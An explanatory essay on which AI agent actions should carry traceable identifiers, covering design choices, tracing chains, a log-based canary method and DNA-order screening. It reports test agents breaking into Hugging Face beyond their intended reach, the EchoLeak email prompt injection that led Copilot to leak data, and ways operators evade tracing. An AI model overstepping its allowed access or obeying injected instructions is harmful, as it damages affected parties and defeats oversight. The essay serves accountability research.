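# Which AI agent actions should carry traceable identifiers

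## What an agent identifier is and why not every action needs one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying something or sending a request to a website, with little human direction. An agent identifier is a string of characters attached to such an action. It shows that an agent was involved, and it may show which one. An identifier is traceable if someone with the right authority can use it to find a person or company that is legally responsible for the action.

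Other fields have long used similar identifiers. People can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance and incident history, and a household appliance's serial number helps the maker recall it, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems*. People have proposed something similar for AI agents since at least January 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks. Agents now book travel, fill in forms and pay at checkouts. Meta says more than ten million people in the US and Canada set up its personal agent, Muse, within about six weeks of its launch in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*.

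An AI agent can take hundreds of separate actions to complete a single errand. An identifier that makes sense on a bank transfer may not make sense on a page view, so the practical question is which actions should carry one.

### One agent's errand

Suppose a researcher, Mara, asks an agent to arrange her trip to a conference in Lisbon and process her survey data before she leaves. Mara is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for (many papers say "user"). The company that runs the agent for her is the deployer. The deployer doesn't have to be the company that built the underlying model. Microsoft, for instance, has put OpenAI's models into its own products. The running copy of the agent that holds Mara's instructions and history is an instance. The deployer may be running a million other instances at the same time, and they can behave quite differently because their principals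 want different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

The agent starts by reading the conference's web page. The company that runs the site is the service provider, the term for whoever receives an agent's request. It returns the page the agent asked for. The agent hasn't bought anything, promised anything or messaged a stranger on Mara's behalf.

Next the agent emails a guesthouse near the venue to ask whether Mara can arrive after midnight. The email company is the service provider, but the guesthouse owner is the one with something at stake. The owner has never met Mara and may well assume she typed the message herself.

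Then the agent buys a plane ticket. This action involves two service providers, the airline and the bank that handles the payment. It also moves money and commits Mara to a contract. If the agent has misread her dates or bought forty tickets, both companies have a reason to ask who is responsible for the order.

Last, the agent rents a server from a cloud company for two hours to process the survey data. This request is routine. A request for ten thousand AI chips for a month might go through the same interface, but that much computing power could train a large model or run a vast number of additional agents.

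The deployer can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, while the airline sees only an order for a ticket and knows nothing of the server. For that reason, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looks first to deployers to attach identifiers. Someone who runs an agent on their own hardware has no separate deployer and would have to attach the identifier themselves.

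### What counts as an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* splits an ID into an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance, which for a chatbot means roughly one chat session. It can be random or encode something, such as when the instance started. The attributes are any information that goes with the string, such as the deployer's name, safety certifications, or earlier incidents. An ID can include its attributes directly or link to a database that holds them.

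The airline may learn nothing from the string alone. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare it to a licence plate. A passer-by learns little from the plate, but a registry can connect it to a legal person. Traceability depends on those records. If a deployer put a random number on every action but kept no list of which principal had which number, nobody could use the numbers to trace an action to its principal.

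Several existing tools do part of this job and are easily mistaken for identifiers. One is disclosure, which means telling the other party that it is dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act includes a duty of this kind. With disclosure, the guesthouse owner would know that software wrote the email, but not which system wrote it or on whose behalf.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in text, images or audio that a model has generated, and it can show that the content came from an AI. It cannot mark a ticket order, which has no picture or paragraph to hide the pattern in. Hostile users can also often remove watermarks.

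API keys come closer to identifying an agent. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and a service issues keys so that it can recognise its customers' requests. The airline's key would point to Mara's account with the airline. That key has no connection to the one she holds at the cloud company, so nobody can use it to follow one agent across both. The airline also can't use the key to tell her agent apart from any other program that uses the same key. Adding the agent's name to each request doesn't solve this because, as *IDs for AI Systems* notes, an attacker can copy the name.

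Activity logs record an agent's inputs and actions, and either the deployer or the service provider can keep them. They help investigators after something has gone wrong. But the guesthouse owner cannot see a log when the email arrives, and an investigator who has the airline's log and the deployer's still needs a string that appears in both to match their entries.

### Three design questions

*Visibility into AI Agents* divides the design of an identifier into three decisions: which outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is to a particular agent. The paper uses "output" to mean anything the agent produces, including an action such as a request to a service.

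Which outputs carry the identifier depends partly on their format and partly on what they do in the world. It is technically simple for a request to a service provider to carry one in a header, a line of text sent with the request. An image needs a watermark, which has the weakness already described. The paper recommends concentrating on outputs that are significant in their effects.

For a payment, Chan and colleagues say the identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party to the transaction, the provider of the bank's software interface, or any combination of these. They add that other agents may sometimes need to see it too, because some risks arise only when agents interact.

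An identifier can point to one particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The less specific kind is little more than machine-readable disclosure, though it would be enough for a government that wanted to count how often agents operate in finance. Investigating an incident requires the specific kind, which is harder to build because the recipient needs assurance that the identifier belongs to the instance that sent it. The paper suggests that this may take cryptographic methods like those that verify what software a computer is running.

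A designer can combine the answers freely. For example, Mara's ticket order could carry an identifier for her exact instance that only the bank can read, while the airline learns only that an agent placed the order.

### By type or by amount

Which actions should carry identifiers depends on a distinction the paper makes between two kinds of significant outputs. Some "may merit identifiers by virtue of the task the agent is accomplishing", such as a purchase made for the user. Others may matter only beyond some threshold, such as a request for computing resources above a certain amount.

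A type rule requires an identifier for every action of a certain kind, whatever its size. Under a type rule for purchases, Mara's plane ticket and a two-euro bus fare both need identifiers. A threshold rule requires an identifier only when an action exceeds a set amount, rate or quantity. Under a threshold rule for computing power, the ten thousand chips need an identifier but the two-hour server does not.

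A type rule takes less work to apply than a threshold rule, because a deployer only has to recognise the type of action, such as a purchase. For a threshold rule, someone has to choose a unit, measure each request in it, and decide whether ten small requests from the same principal count as one large one. That last decision is awkward when an agent can hand parts of its task to copies of itself.

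Real actions are harder to sort under the two rules than the pair of examples suggests. Chan and colleagues give no test for deciding which rule fits which action, and no figure for any threshold. They treat purchases as candidates for identifiers by type. But when they discuss real-time monitoring (software that watches an agent while it acts), they suggest flagging economic transactions "above a certain amount". These positions are consistent, because identifying an action and flagging it are different measures, but "payments" is still too broad a category to determine which rule applies.

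It is similarly unclear how much computing power an agent would have to rent for the activity to count as high-risk. Hadfield and colleagues list renting AI chips with opening bank accounts and synthesising biological materials as higher-risk activities for which an agent might have to supply further information on top of an ID, but they don't specify an amount. The words "AI chips" may already work as a rough threshold, since they exclude the ordinary server in Mara's errand. But a student can rent a single AI chip for an afternoon, and it is hard to see why that should count as high-risk.

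None of this is a finished scheme. *Visibility into AI Agents* surveys options but does not advocate implementing them immediately, and it calls for more research on feasibility and on how to limit the harms. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experimentation, especially where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, which would cover both Mara's email and her ticket. In one experiment it describes, companies that let AI systems make payments would slow down requests that arrive without an ID, though it says those requests should still get through.

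### How much agents do, and the cost of marking all of it

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports that AI agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days. Packer's company, Quantable Analytics, sells a service that detects agents, so it has no obvious motive to report a low number. The count covers AI assistants that browse a site and can act on it for a person, like the one Mara uses. Ordinary bots made up another 44% of visitors, and excluding them from the total raises the agents' share to 0.35%. The count probably misses agents that work through APIs, as one renting a server might, because it covers only website visits.

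Much larger published figures include other kinds of automated traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), a report from the network company Cloudflare, states that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. It presents this as a milestone for "agent traffic", but the total includes every kind of bot, including the crawlers that collect pages for training AI models. The security firm DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about half came from two Meta crawlers, while browser-driven agents like Mara's sent 58.2 million requests in September.

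That small share may grow. Rijo, citing figures from HUMAN Security, another security firm, reports that agent traffic on the sites it protects was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September. In the same data, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled within the month, but at present a rule requiring identifiers on every action would mostly apply to page views.

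Putting a traceable identifier on every action would expose more about the people who use agents, because an agent's activity can reveal nearly as much about a person as the person's own activity would. Hadfield and colleagues also warn of friction, including for people who have to prove to a website that they are not agents. Someone would also have to store and interpret the information, and Chan and colleagues observe that fuller records take more resources and expertise to analyse. Both groups conclude that requirements should be stricter when the stakes are higher. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to human customers, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

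By that standard, Mara's page view is a poor candidate for an identifier. The conference site loses almost nothing if the request is anonymous, whereas identifying every request would leave a record of everything her agent read for her. Heavy traffic could change this, because a small site that copes with one agent can fail under a hundred thousand, and its owner would then have good reason to want to know whose they were.

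## How an identifier leads from an action to a responsible person

An identifier does not itself name anyone, so using it to hold someone responsible for an agent's action requires five steps. First, the service provider stores the identifier with its record of the action. Second, someone notices harm and reports it. Third, the deployer, or a registry that links identifiers to principals, finds the account behind the identifier. Fourth, a court order or another legal process links the account to a person or company. Fifth, a remedy follows, such as a shutdown, a fine or a payment to the victim.

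A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identifiers would work at scale. Evidence on the whole chain is still limited to a few worked scenarios, long experience with tracing illegal phone calls, and one incident in July 2026 in which investigators had no agent identifier to work from.

### A scam call traced to its source

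In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine a user who has an agent make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, and each of them places calls through a telephone service. Each sub-agent sends the service its ID, which names the deployer and links to the ID of the agent that created the sub-agent. The service adds the sub-agent's ID to its call detail record, the entry it keeps for each call.

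Some of the victims complain to the telephone company, which tells the police. The victims never saw an identifier, but they know roughly when the phone rang and on which number, so the company can find the call record. The police read the deployers' names from the IDs and get a warrant if they need one to see the deployers' logs. They then follow the links from the sub-agents to the parent agent and on to the user. The links also show that calls placed through three different deployers belong to one operation, which no single deployer could have seen.

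Without IDs, the police could still ask internet providers who was using the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company had recorded them. This can work, but it takes more time and perhaps another warrant. Chan and colleagues therefore concede that, on a conservative reading, IDs would only save investigators time in this case.

Investigations of illegal phone calls support that modest estimate. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, describes a process called traceback, in which government and phone companies work together to follow an illegal call to its origin. They need it because many illegal callers falsify the number the victim sees. Traceback does not depend on the caller giving true information, and it was in use before anyone proposed IDs for AI agents.

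### Where the chain breaks

The telephone company can store an identifier only if the agent sends one. A scammer can avoid sending one by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue IDs or by running an open model on their own computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company could refuse to connect agents without an ID. People who run their own agents for honest reasons would then need an easy way to get an ID, or they would lose access too.

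Even honest principals have a reason to prefer untraceable agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that anyone who uses an agent knows they risk liability for what it does. Hiding is also easier with an agent, because starting a new instance of a model takes almost no effort, whereas a person who wants to act under another name has to steal an identity or set up a company.

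Even when an action carries an identifier, the identifier may belong to someone else, because attackers can steal identifiers and owners can lend them. Chan and colleagues expect owners to be somewhat reluctant to lend, since a borrower could do lasting damage to the reputation attached to the identifier. But they see no easy way to stop someone from using a valid identifier to buy goods and then giving the goods to someone else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

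The deployer's records are another weak point, because the log of what the instance read and did may be deleted before the record that connects the identifier to an account. Investigators could then find the account, but they couldn't tell whether the principal gave a harmful instruction, the agent misread a harmless one, or an attacker hijacked the agent through a web page. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Someone whose agent buys a ticket in March for a flight in June may discover only at the airport that the date is wrong, and by then a 30-day log would have been deleted.

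The links between agents are also easy to break. A deployer can record that one instance started another, but Chan and colleagues note that a user can get around this by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

The trace may then lead to someone in a country that legal process cannot reach. In 2020 about half of US call tracebacks ended with a foreign origin, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a blog post by a company that sells software to phone carriers. The share has fallen since. The figures cover only a sample of suspected illegal calls, but they suggest how often a successful trace can still end outside the victim's country. Arbel and colleagues add that a principal may be dead, hard to locate or "judgment-proof" (too poor to pay what a court awards).

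The person at the end of the chain may not be at fault. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, lists other possible causes: bad input data, a malicious sub-agent or tool, or faulty communication between agents. If a hacked hotel site tricks Mara's agent into emailing her passport scan to a stranger, tracing the email correctly will lead to Mara, who is the victim.

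People give four different reasons for wanting agents to be traceable, and these breaks don't damage them equally.

### Stopping harm in progress

People can stop an agent without knowing who owns it. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that gathers recommendations for its user from many websites and begins to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading services. Each service could cancel the agent's API key, but the agent could continue at services that had not yet noticed the problem. If the agent has an ID, several services can report the same ID to its deployer, which can shut the instance down and then tell the user.

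Reporting a running agent to its deployer requires an identifier specific to the instance, a way to contact the deployer, and speed. It doesn't require a court, a solvent principal or a finding of fault. Deleted logs hardly matter, since the agent is still running. Reporting fails if the deployer ignores the report or if the agent has no deployer.

US regulators can cut a phone company off from the phone network if it ignores reports of unlawful traffic. Bercu (2025) told a congressional committee that phone providers must now understand where their traffic comes from and act when they learn that it is unlawful. If a provider doesn't comply, the FCC can remove it from an official database or direct other companies to block its traffic. A similar rule for agents would press deployers to act on reports, even when nobody could find the scammer. It would not affect a self-run agent, which a service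 provider could block only from its own service.

### Compensating victims

A victim needs every step of the chain to get compensation. The victim has to find a defendant whom a court can reach and who can pay, and then show that this defendant is liable. Arbel and colleagues call the connection between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity". They argue that a court cannot begin to assess negligence without this connection, but they do not treat it as enough to win a case.

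An identifier adds little when the transaction record already includes someone's name. If Mara's agent buys forty plane tickets by mistake, the airline has her name and card details. A person who has lost money to an automated phone call has neither for the scammer, so an identifier could help a lot in finding them. But the victim gains little by learning the name of a scammer who has no assets and lives in a country that won't cooperate.

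Companies that do business with each other can partly avoid having to work out who was at fault by agreeing in advance who is accountable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, suggests assigning accountability to particular roles or system owners, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This would help an airline and a travel agency that have a contract, but not parties with no prior agreement.

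### Deterring misuse

The argument from deterrence is about people who have not yet done anything wrong. In its simplest form it rests on one multiplication:

expected sanction = chance that investigators trace the offender × penalty

In a hypothetical case where the penalty is $10,000 and investigators trace 5% of offenders, the expected sanction is $500. If identifiers raise the tracing rate to 40%, the expected sanction rises to $4,000. A scam that earns $2,000 is profitable at the 5% rate but loses money at 40%. The same reasoning applies to carelessness. A principal who could prevent an otherwise certain accident by spending $1,000 on supervision saves money by doing so only at the 40% rate.

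Identifiers could produce a rise of that size just by saving investigators' time, the one benefit that Chan and colleagues were willing to claim in the scam-call scenario. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fraud unit has 2,000 working hours and 1,000 complaints. At 40 hours a case, it can trace 50 callers, or 5%. If identifiers cut the work to five hours a case, it can trace 400, or 40%. The expected sanction is then eight times as high, even though the unit could already have traced any single caller without identifiers. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that existing methods are good enough for any one agent incident, and that the problem is the number of separate investigations.

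The calculation assumes that offenders can pay and can't avoid the identifier. A person who has only $1,000 can't lose more than that to a fine, so a 40% chance of being traced gives an expected sanction of $400, less than a solvent offender faces at 5%. Offenders who switch to self-run agents still face the old 5% chance of being traced. If half of them switch, the average chance falls from 40% to 22.5%, and those who switch are probably the ones who most needed deterring.

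Experience with illegal calls suggests that such evasion is common. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the FCC has issued fines, revoked certifications and disconnected phone companies that broke the rules. Scammers may adapt, for instance by adopting internet-based calling and AI, which has left technical solutions only partly effective.

Deterrence also works only on harm that a person could have prevented. Arbel and colleagues argue that principals often can't predict or supervise what a capable agent does, so penalties for humans will solve only a small share of the problem. They want the law to be able to sanction agents directly, through AI-run companies owned by identifiable humans. That is a far larger project than attaching identifiers, but their criticism holds without it, because a more certain penalty does not lead a careful person to take more precautions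 against harm they had no way to foresee.

### Learning from incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose investigating agent incidents the way aviation investigators study crashes, to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. The information they ask for is mostly technical: logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools it used. They recommend that deployers store logs with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. Investigators do not need the principal's legal name to find the cause of an incident or prevent another.

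EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public notices describe what happened, but they don't show whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the assistant's intermediate prompts and its written reasoning.

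Investigators use the identifier to find the right log. OpenAI already uses a conversation ID this way when a user reports a problem. For incidents that involve several agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends IDs that distinguish each instance, because otherwise investigators can't tell which of several identical copies took an action.

Investigators can still learn from an incident despite several of the problems that prevent compensation, such as a principal who is foreign or has no money, but not if the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. If a rule required identifiers on purchases but let deployers delete the logs after a month, investigators could after that identify the account behind a purchase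 but not explain what went wrong.

### Forged identifiers and false accusations

If an attacker attaches someone else's identifier to a scam, the attacker escapes and the identifier leads to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues warn that this person may not have the money or expertise to defend themselves and point out flaws in the ID system. The researchers advise against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation, and say that everyone who can see an ID should be able to learn when someone has compromised it.

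Identifiers could be accurate overall and still often be wrong for harmful actions, because people who plan to do harm have the most reason to forge them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that agents take a million actions with identifiers, that 100 of those actions are harmful, and that attackers have forged the identifier on 60 of the harmful ones. Across all the actions, 99.994% of the identifiers are correct, but police investigate the harmful ones, where 60% of the identifiers lead to the wrong person.

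The deployer's log can help clear a person who is wrongly accused, because a complete log should contain no record of a request that their instance never sent. A customer whose deployer stores nothing loses that defence, so honest users have a reason to want logs kept even though the logs threaten their privacy. The log does not help when a thief has taken over the whole account, because it will then contain the request.

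### How investigators linked the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had used AI to reconstruct what happened, but it still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model ran on a company's servers or the attacker's own.

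The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't know the agents were its own either. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with one of its tests. At that point nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff searched files from an account that the agents had used for storage at a third company, and found login credentials for Hugging Face. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was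 responsible.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records that neither could interpret alone. They did so four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and only because OpenAI had noticed something wrong on its own side.

The case gives mixed support to the arguments for tracing. OpenAI's statement confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the agents on its own systems before the two teams were in contact, so it didn't need to know whose agents they were to do that. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents continuing to attack OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July. If Hugging Face had known whom to call when it found the intrusion, OpenAI might have shut its agents down several days sooner.

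An ordinary identifier scheme would probably not have supplied that information. OpenAI had not intended these agents to reach the internet in this way, so an identifier that its systems attached to authorised traffic could easily have been missing from their traffic. The agents also used Hugging Face users' credentials, so anyone who trusted the account names alone would have suspected the wrong people.

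The case was also easy in one respect, because the responsible party was a large company that monitored its own systems and came forward. Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases, in which a malicious operator hides their tracks or an AI with no human principal runs on poorly monitored computers.

### Tracing agents through deployers' logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for investigators to match the two sides' records deliberately, without asking agents to register or identify themselves beforehand. Their method relies on the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a model on a deployer's servers, where the deployer logs it under an account.

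Suppose a scam agent keeps phoning people. An investigator answers one of the calls and mentions a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the conversation to the model, so the code ends up in the deployer's log. The investigator then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating deployer. Each deployer searches its own logs for that window, so the investigator never sees anyone else's conversations. The deployer that finds the code can identify the session and the account, then either suspend the account itself or release the details through legal process.

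Chocron and colleagues call the planted item a canary. In their tests, searches recovered every code they had planted in a conversation or in a server's response during a hacking exercise. Codes on web pages were less reliable because some agents use a second AI to extract the useful text before the main model sees it. Even then, each visible code with plotted results got through more than 60% of the time.

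A scammer can defeat a code by having another program reword everything the agent hears. For such cases, the researchers replaced codes with properties of the content, such as a caller's emotional state or the layout of a web page. Each property is common on its own, so the investigator secretly picks a combination, and the deployer uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain most of those properties. The table shows Chocron and colleagues' results with five planted properties.

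| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In "targeted rewriting", the operator knows the full list of possible properties, but not which five are in use, and alters every one it finds. This nearly defeats the method in conversations, though planting nine properties instead of five raised the detection rate to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, details that a scammer might need. An operator could instead discard any conversation that looks marked, but under the stricter setting the researchers tested, this also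 discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

False matches are a bigger obstacle than they appear in the table. If 10,000 conversations are under way in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the correct one. A stricter rule, which requires six of the nine properties, cuts that to about 20 but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for human review, and say a deployer should do that review before acting on a match. A second round with a new combination would presumably shorten the list, if the agent was still available to receive it.

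These numbers come from laboratory tests. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises is based on 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method can't find an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers, and it depends on an honest deployer that keeps logs. Investigators also have to put something in front of the agent while it is still active, or guess where it will go next.

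Within those limits, the method weakens the case for marking every action. If an agent on a hosted model keeps calling, posting or browsing, investigators may be able to find its account without an identifier. Some transactions already produce a usable code. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long string as a canary if it is unique within the time window, and the booking reference the airline sends Mara's agent might well qualify. The airline could request a search for that reference if the deployer still had the log.

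An identifier works better than a log search when an agent acts once and disappears, or when the complaint arrives after the deployer has deleted its logs but kept its list of accounts. It also tells the victim which deployer to contact, while a log search requires asking every deployer that might be involved. For self-run agents, there are no logs to search, but a service provider can still refuse requests that arrive without an identifier. Refusing them also turns away honest people, so the action has to be serious enough to justify it.

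## Actions that need an identifier because of what they are

A rule based on the type of action makes sense when an action's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A threshold on price or quantity would miss a single phone call that costs a pensioner their savings, or a small but dangerous parcel from a laboratory supplier.

### What the proposals list

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues single out large financial transactions and contact with humans because both let an AI affect the world directly. The transactions include purchases, share trades and transfers of funds. Contact could be by telephone, online message or through a crowdwork platform (a site where people do small paid tasks). Contact matters to them because an AI that can persuade people to act for it can do much more than it could alone.

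A rule that agents must carry an identifier when they contact humans depends only on the type of action, so it applies to one call as much as to a thousand. A rule for "large" transactions also needs a threshold. Hadfield and colleagues name different higher-risk activities, involving bank accounts, AI chips and biological materials. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions purchases and suggests that identifiers could help pick out transfers of sensitive information.

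These lists overlap very little, but five considerations explain most of the entries.

The action should directly affect the world, which is the condition *IDs for AI Systems* uses. This excludes page views but is far too broad on its own, since it would also include paying a two-euro bus fare, which moves money.

Identifiers also matter more for actions that nobody can undo. A bank can often reverse a card payment and a hotel can cancel a booking, so people can fix many mistakes without learning which agent made them. Hadfield and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency payments lack this protection. Nobody can undo a phone call that has persuaded someone to give away a password, either.

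Harm to people outside the deal probably deserves the most weight. Mara and the airline chose to deal with each other, and an airline that worries about agents can ask for an identifier or refuse the order. People who might fall ill because someone misuses a laboratory order have no such choice. The supplier earns money from the sale and bears little of the harm, so it has less reason to check its customers than the public would like. There is a case for requiring identifiers by law for actions of this kind, rather than leaving the decision to businesses.

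The case for an identifier is also stronger when people already have to identify themselves for the same action. Governments require identity checks for certain financial transactions, and an agent that could skip them would give its principal a way around the law. Legislators have already weighed privacy against accountability for these actions, although they had human customers in mind.

Finally, an identifier is more useful when investigators would otherwise struggle to trace the action. This often conflicts with the previous consideration, because actions already subject to an identity duty tend to be easy to trace.

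The table applies these considerations to eight actions. The entries are rough judgments, and none of the papers scores actions this way.

| Action | Direct effect | Hard to undo | Can harm outsiders | People already identify themselves | Hard to trace otherwise | Identifier by type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | No | Rarely | No | Often | No |
| Call or message to a stranger | Yes | Often | Yes | Rarely | Often | Yes |
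| Ordinary card purchase | Yes | Seldom | Rarely | Partly, through the card | No | No |
| Opening a bank account | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Often not | Often | Yes, if a company handles it |
| Order for synthetic DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly many people | Yes, at suppliers that screen | Sometimes | Yes |
| Renting AI chips | Yes | Partly | At large scale | Varies | Sometimes | Only above a certain size |
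| Securities order | Yes | Usually | Yes, other investors | Yes | Seldom | Yes |

### The hard cases in the table

Messages are the most awkward entry. Mara's email to the guesthouse and a fraudster's email to a pensioner are the same type of action, and size doesn't distinguish them either, so a rule that covers the fraud also covers her question about late check-in. The relationship between the two people can distinguish some cases. "Contacting humans", taken literally, would include a note from Mara's agent to her sister, who knows whom to complain to. A rule limited to first contact with strangers would exclude that note and still cover most scams.

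Even the narrower rule has a drawback. A person can phone a journalist anonymously to report wrongdoing at work. If every agent call to a stranger had to carry a traceable identifier, someone who used an agent to make the same call would lose some of that protection. The phone company could hold the identifier without showing it to the journalist, but this wouldn't help a caller who fears a government that can demand the company's records.

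Opening a bank account should carry an identifier because of what the account makes possible later, even though opening it harms nobody. Hadfield and colleagues worry about agents that gather wealth faster than regulators can respond, whether on a criminal's orders or their own initiative, and they suggest procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. If the bank checks who is behind an account when it is opened, it can connect every later payment from the account to that person. One identifier at the start may therefore replace thousands on small payments.

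That approach works less well for cryptocurrency, which people can hold without an account at any company. An exchange can ask an agent for an identifier, but a direct transfer between two private wallets doesn't go through any business that could refuse it. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards less regulated systems, so requiring an identifier whenever an agent uses a bank account could make some transactions harder to trace.

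A securities order, such as an instruction to buy shares, needs an identifier even though the broker knows its customer, because automated orders can interact in ways that disturb prices for everyone. Some automated orders already carry identifiers. Rentals of AI chips do not all need one, because they range from a single chip to many thousands.

### Synthetic DNA orders

Laboratories buy DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. Vaccine research depends on this service, but someone could also misuse it to obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse, because that is when a digital sequence becomes physical material. The paper cites a 2006 case in which a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox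 DNA without adequately vetting the buyer.

A price threshold would be useless here because dangerous orders don't have to cost more than harmless ones, and either may cost less than a flight. An outbreak could also harm people who had no part in the sale, and a refund wouldn't undo that harm.

Companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The current US policy dates from 5 November 2026 and applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify under the policy: send every such order through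 a screener that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The older framework usefully separated checks on a customer's identity from checks on their legitimacy. Its guidance for suppliers, summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), asked them to assess the customer's identity for every order, whatever it contained, including a contact name, institution and address. Suppliers had to verify that the customer was legitimate only if the order contained a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and some of those orders were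 exempt.

A similar rule for agents could require an identifier on every DNA order but require questions about the principal's purpose only when an order is flagged. Honest researchers would then face little extra work on routine orders.

The identifier would supplement the customer check. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent of a researcher at a respected university and has it place an order. The supplier verifies the university and finds nothing wrong. An identifier for the agent instance would let investigators ask the deployer what the agent had read and who had instructed it, provided the deployer still had the logs. The deployer could delete them long before the supplier's eight-year records expire.

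The 2026 policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. The machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This is a helpful precedent for agents that operate equipment directly, because the requirement applies each time the machine makes DNA. A rule about purchases would apply only once, when the laboratory bought the machine, and would miss everything an agent later made with it.

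The policy's main weakness is that it binds only people and organisations that take federal life sciences funding, who must buy from suppliers that meet the standard. It doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals, and an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the US has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. This is an example of the outsider problem, because a careful supplier pays for screening that benefits people who aren't its customers.

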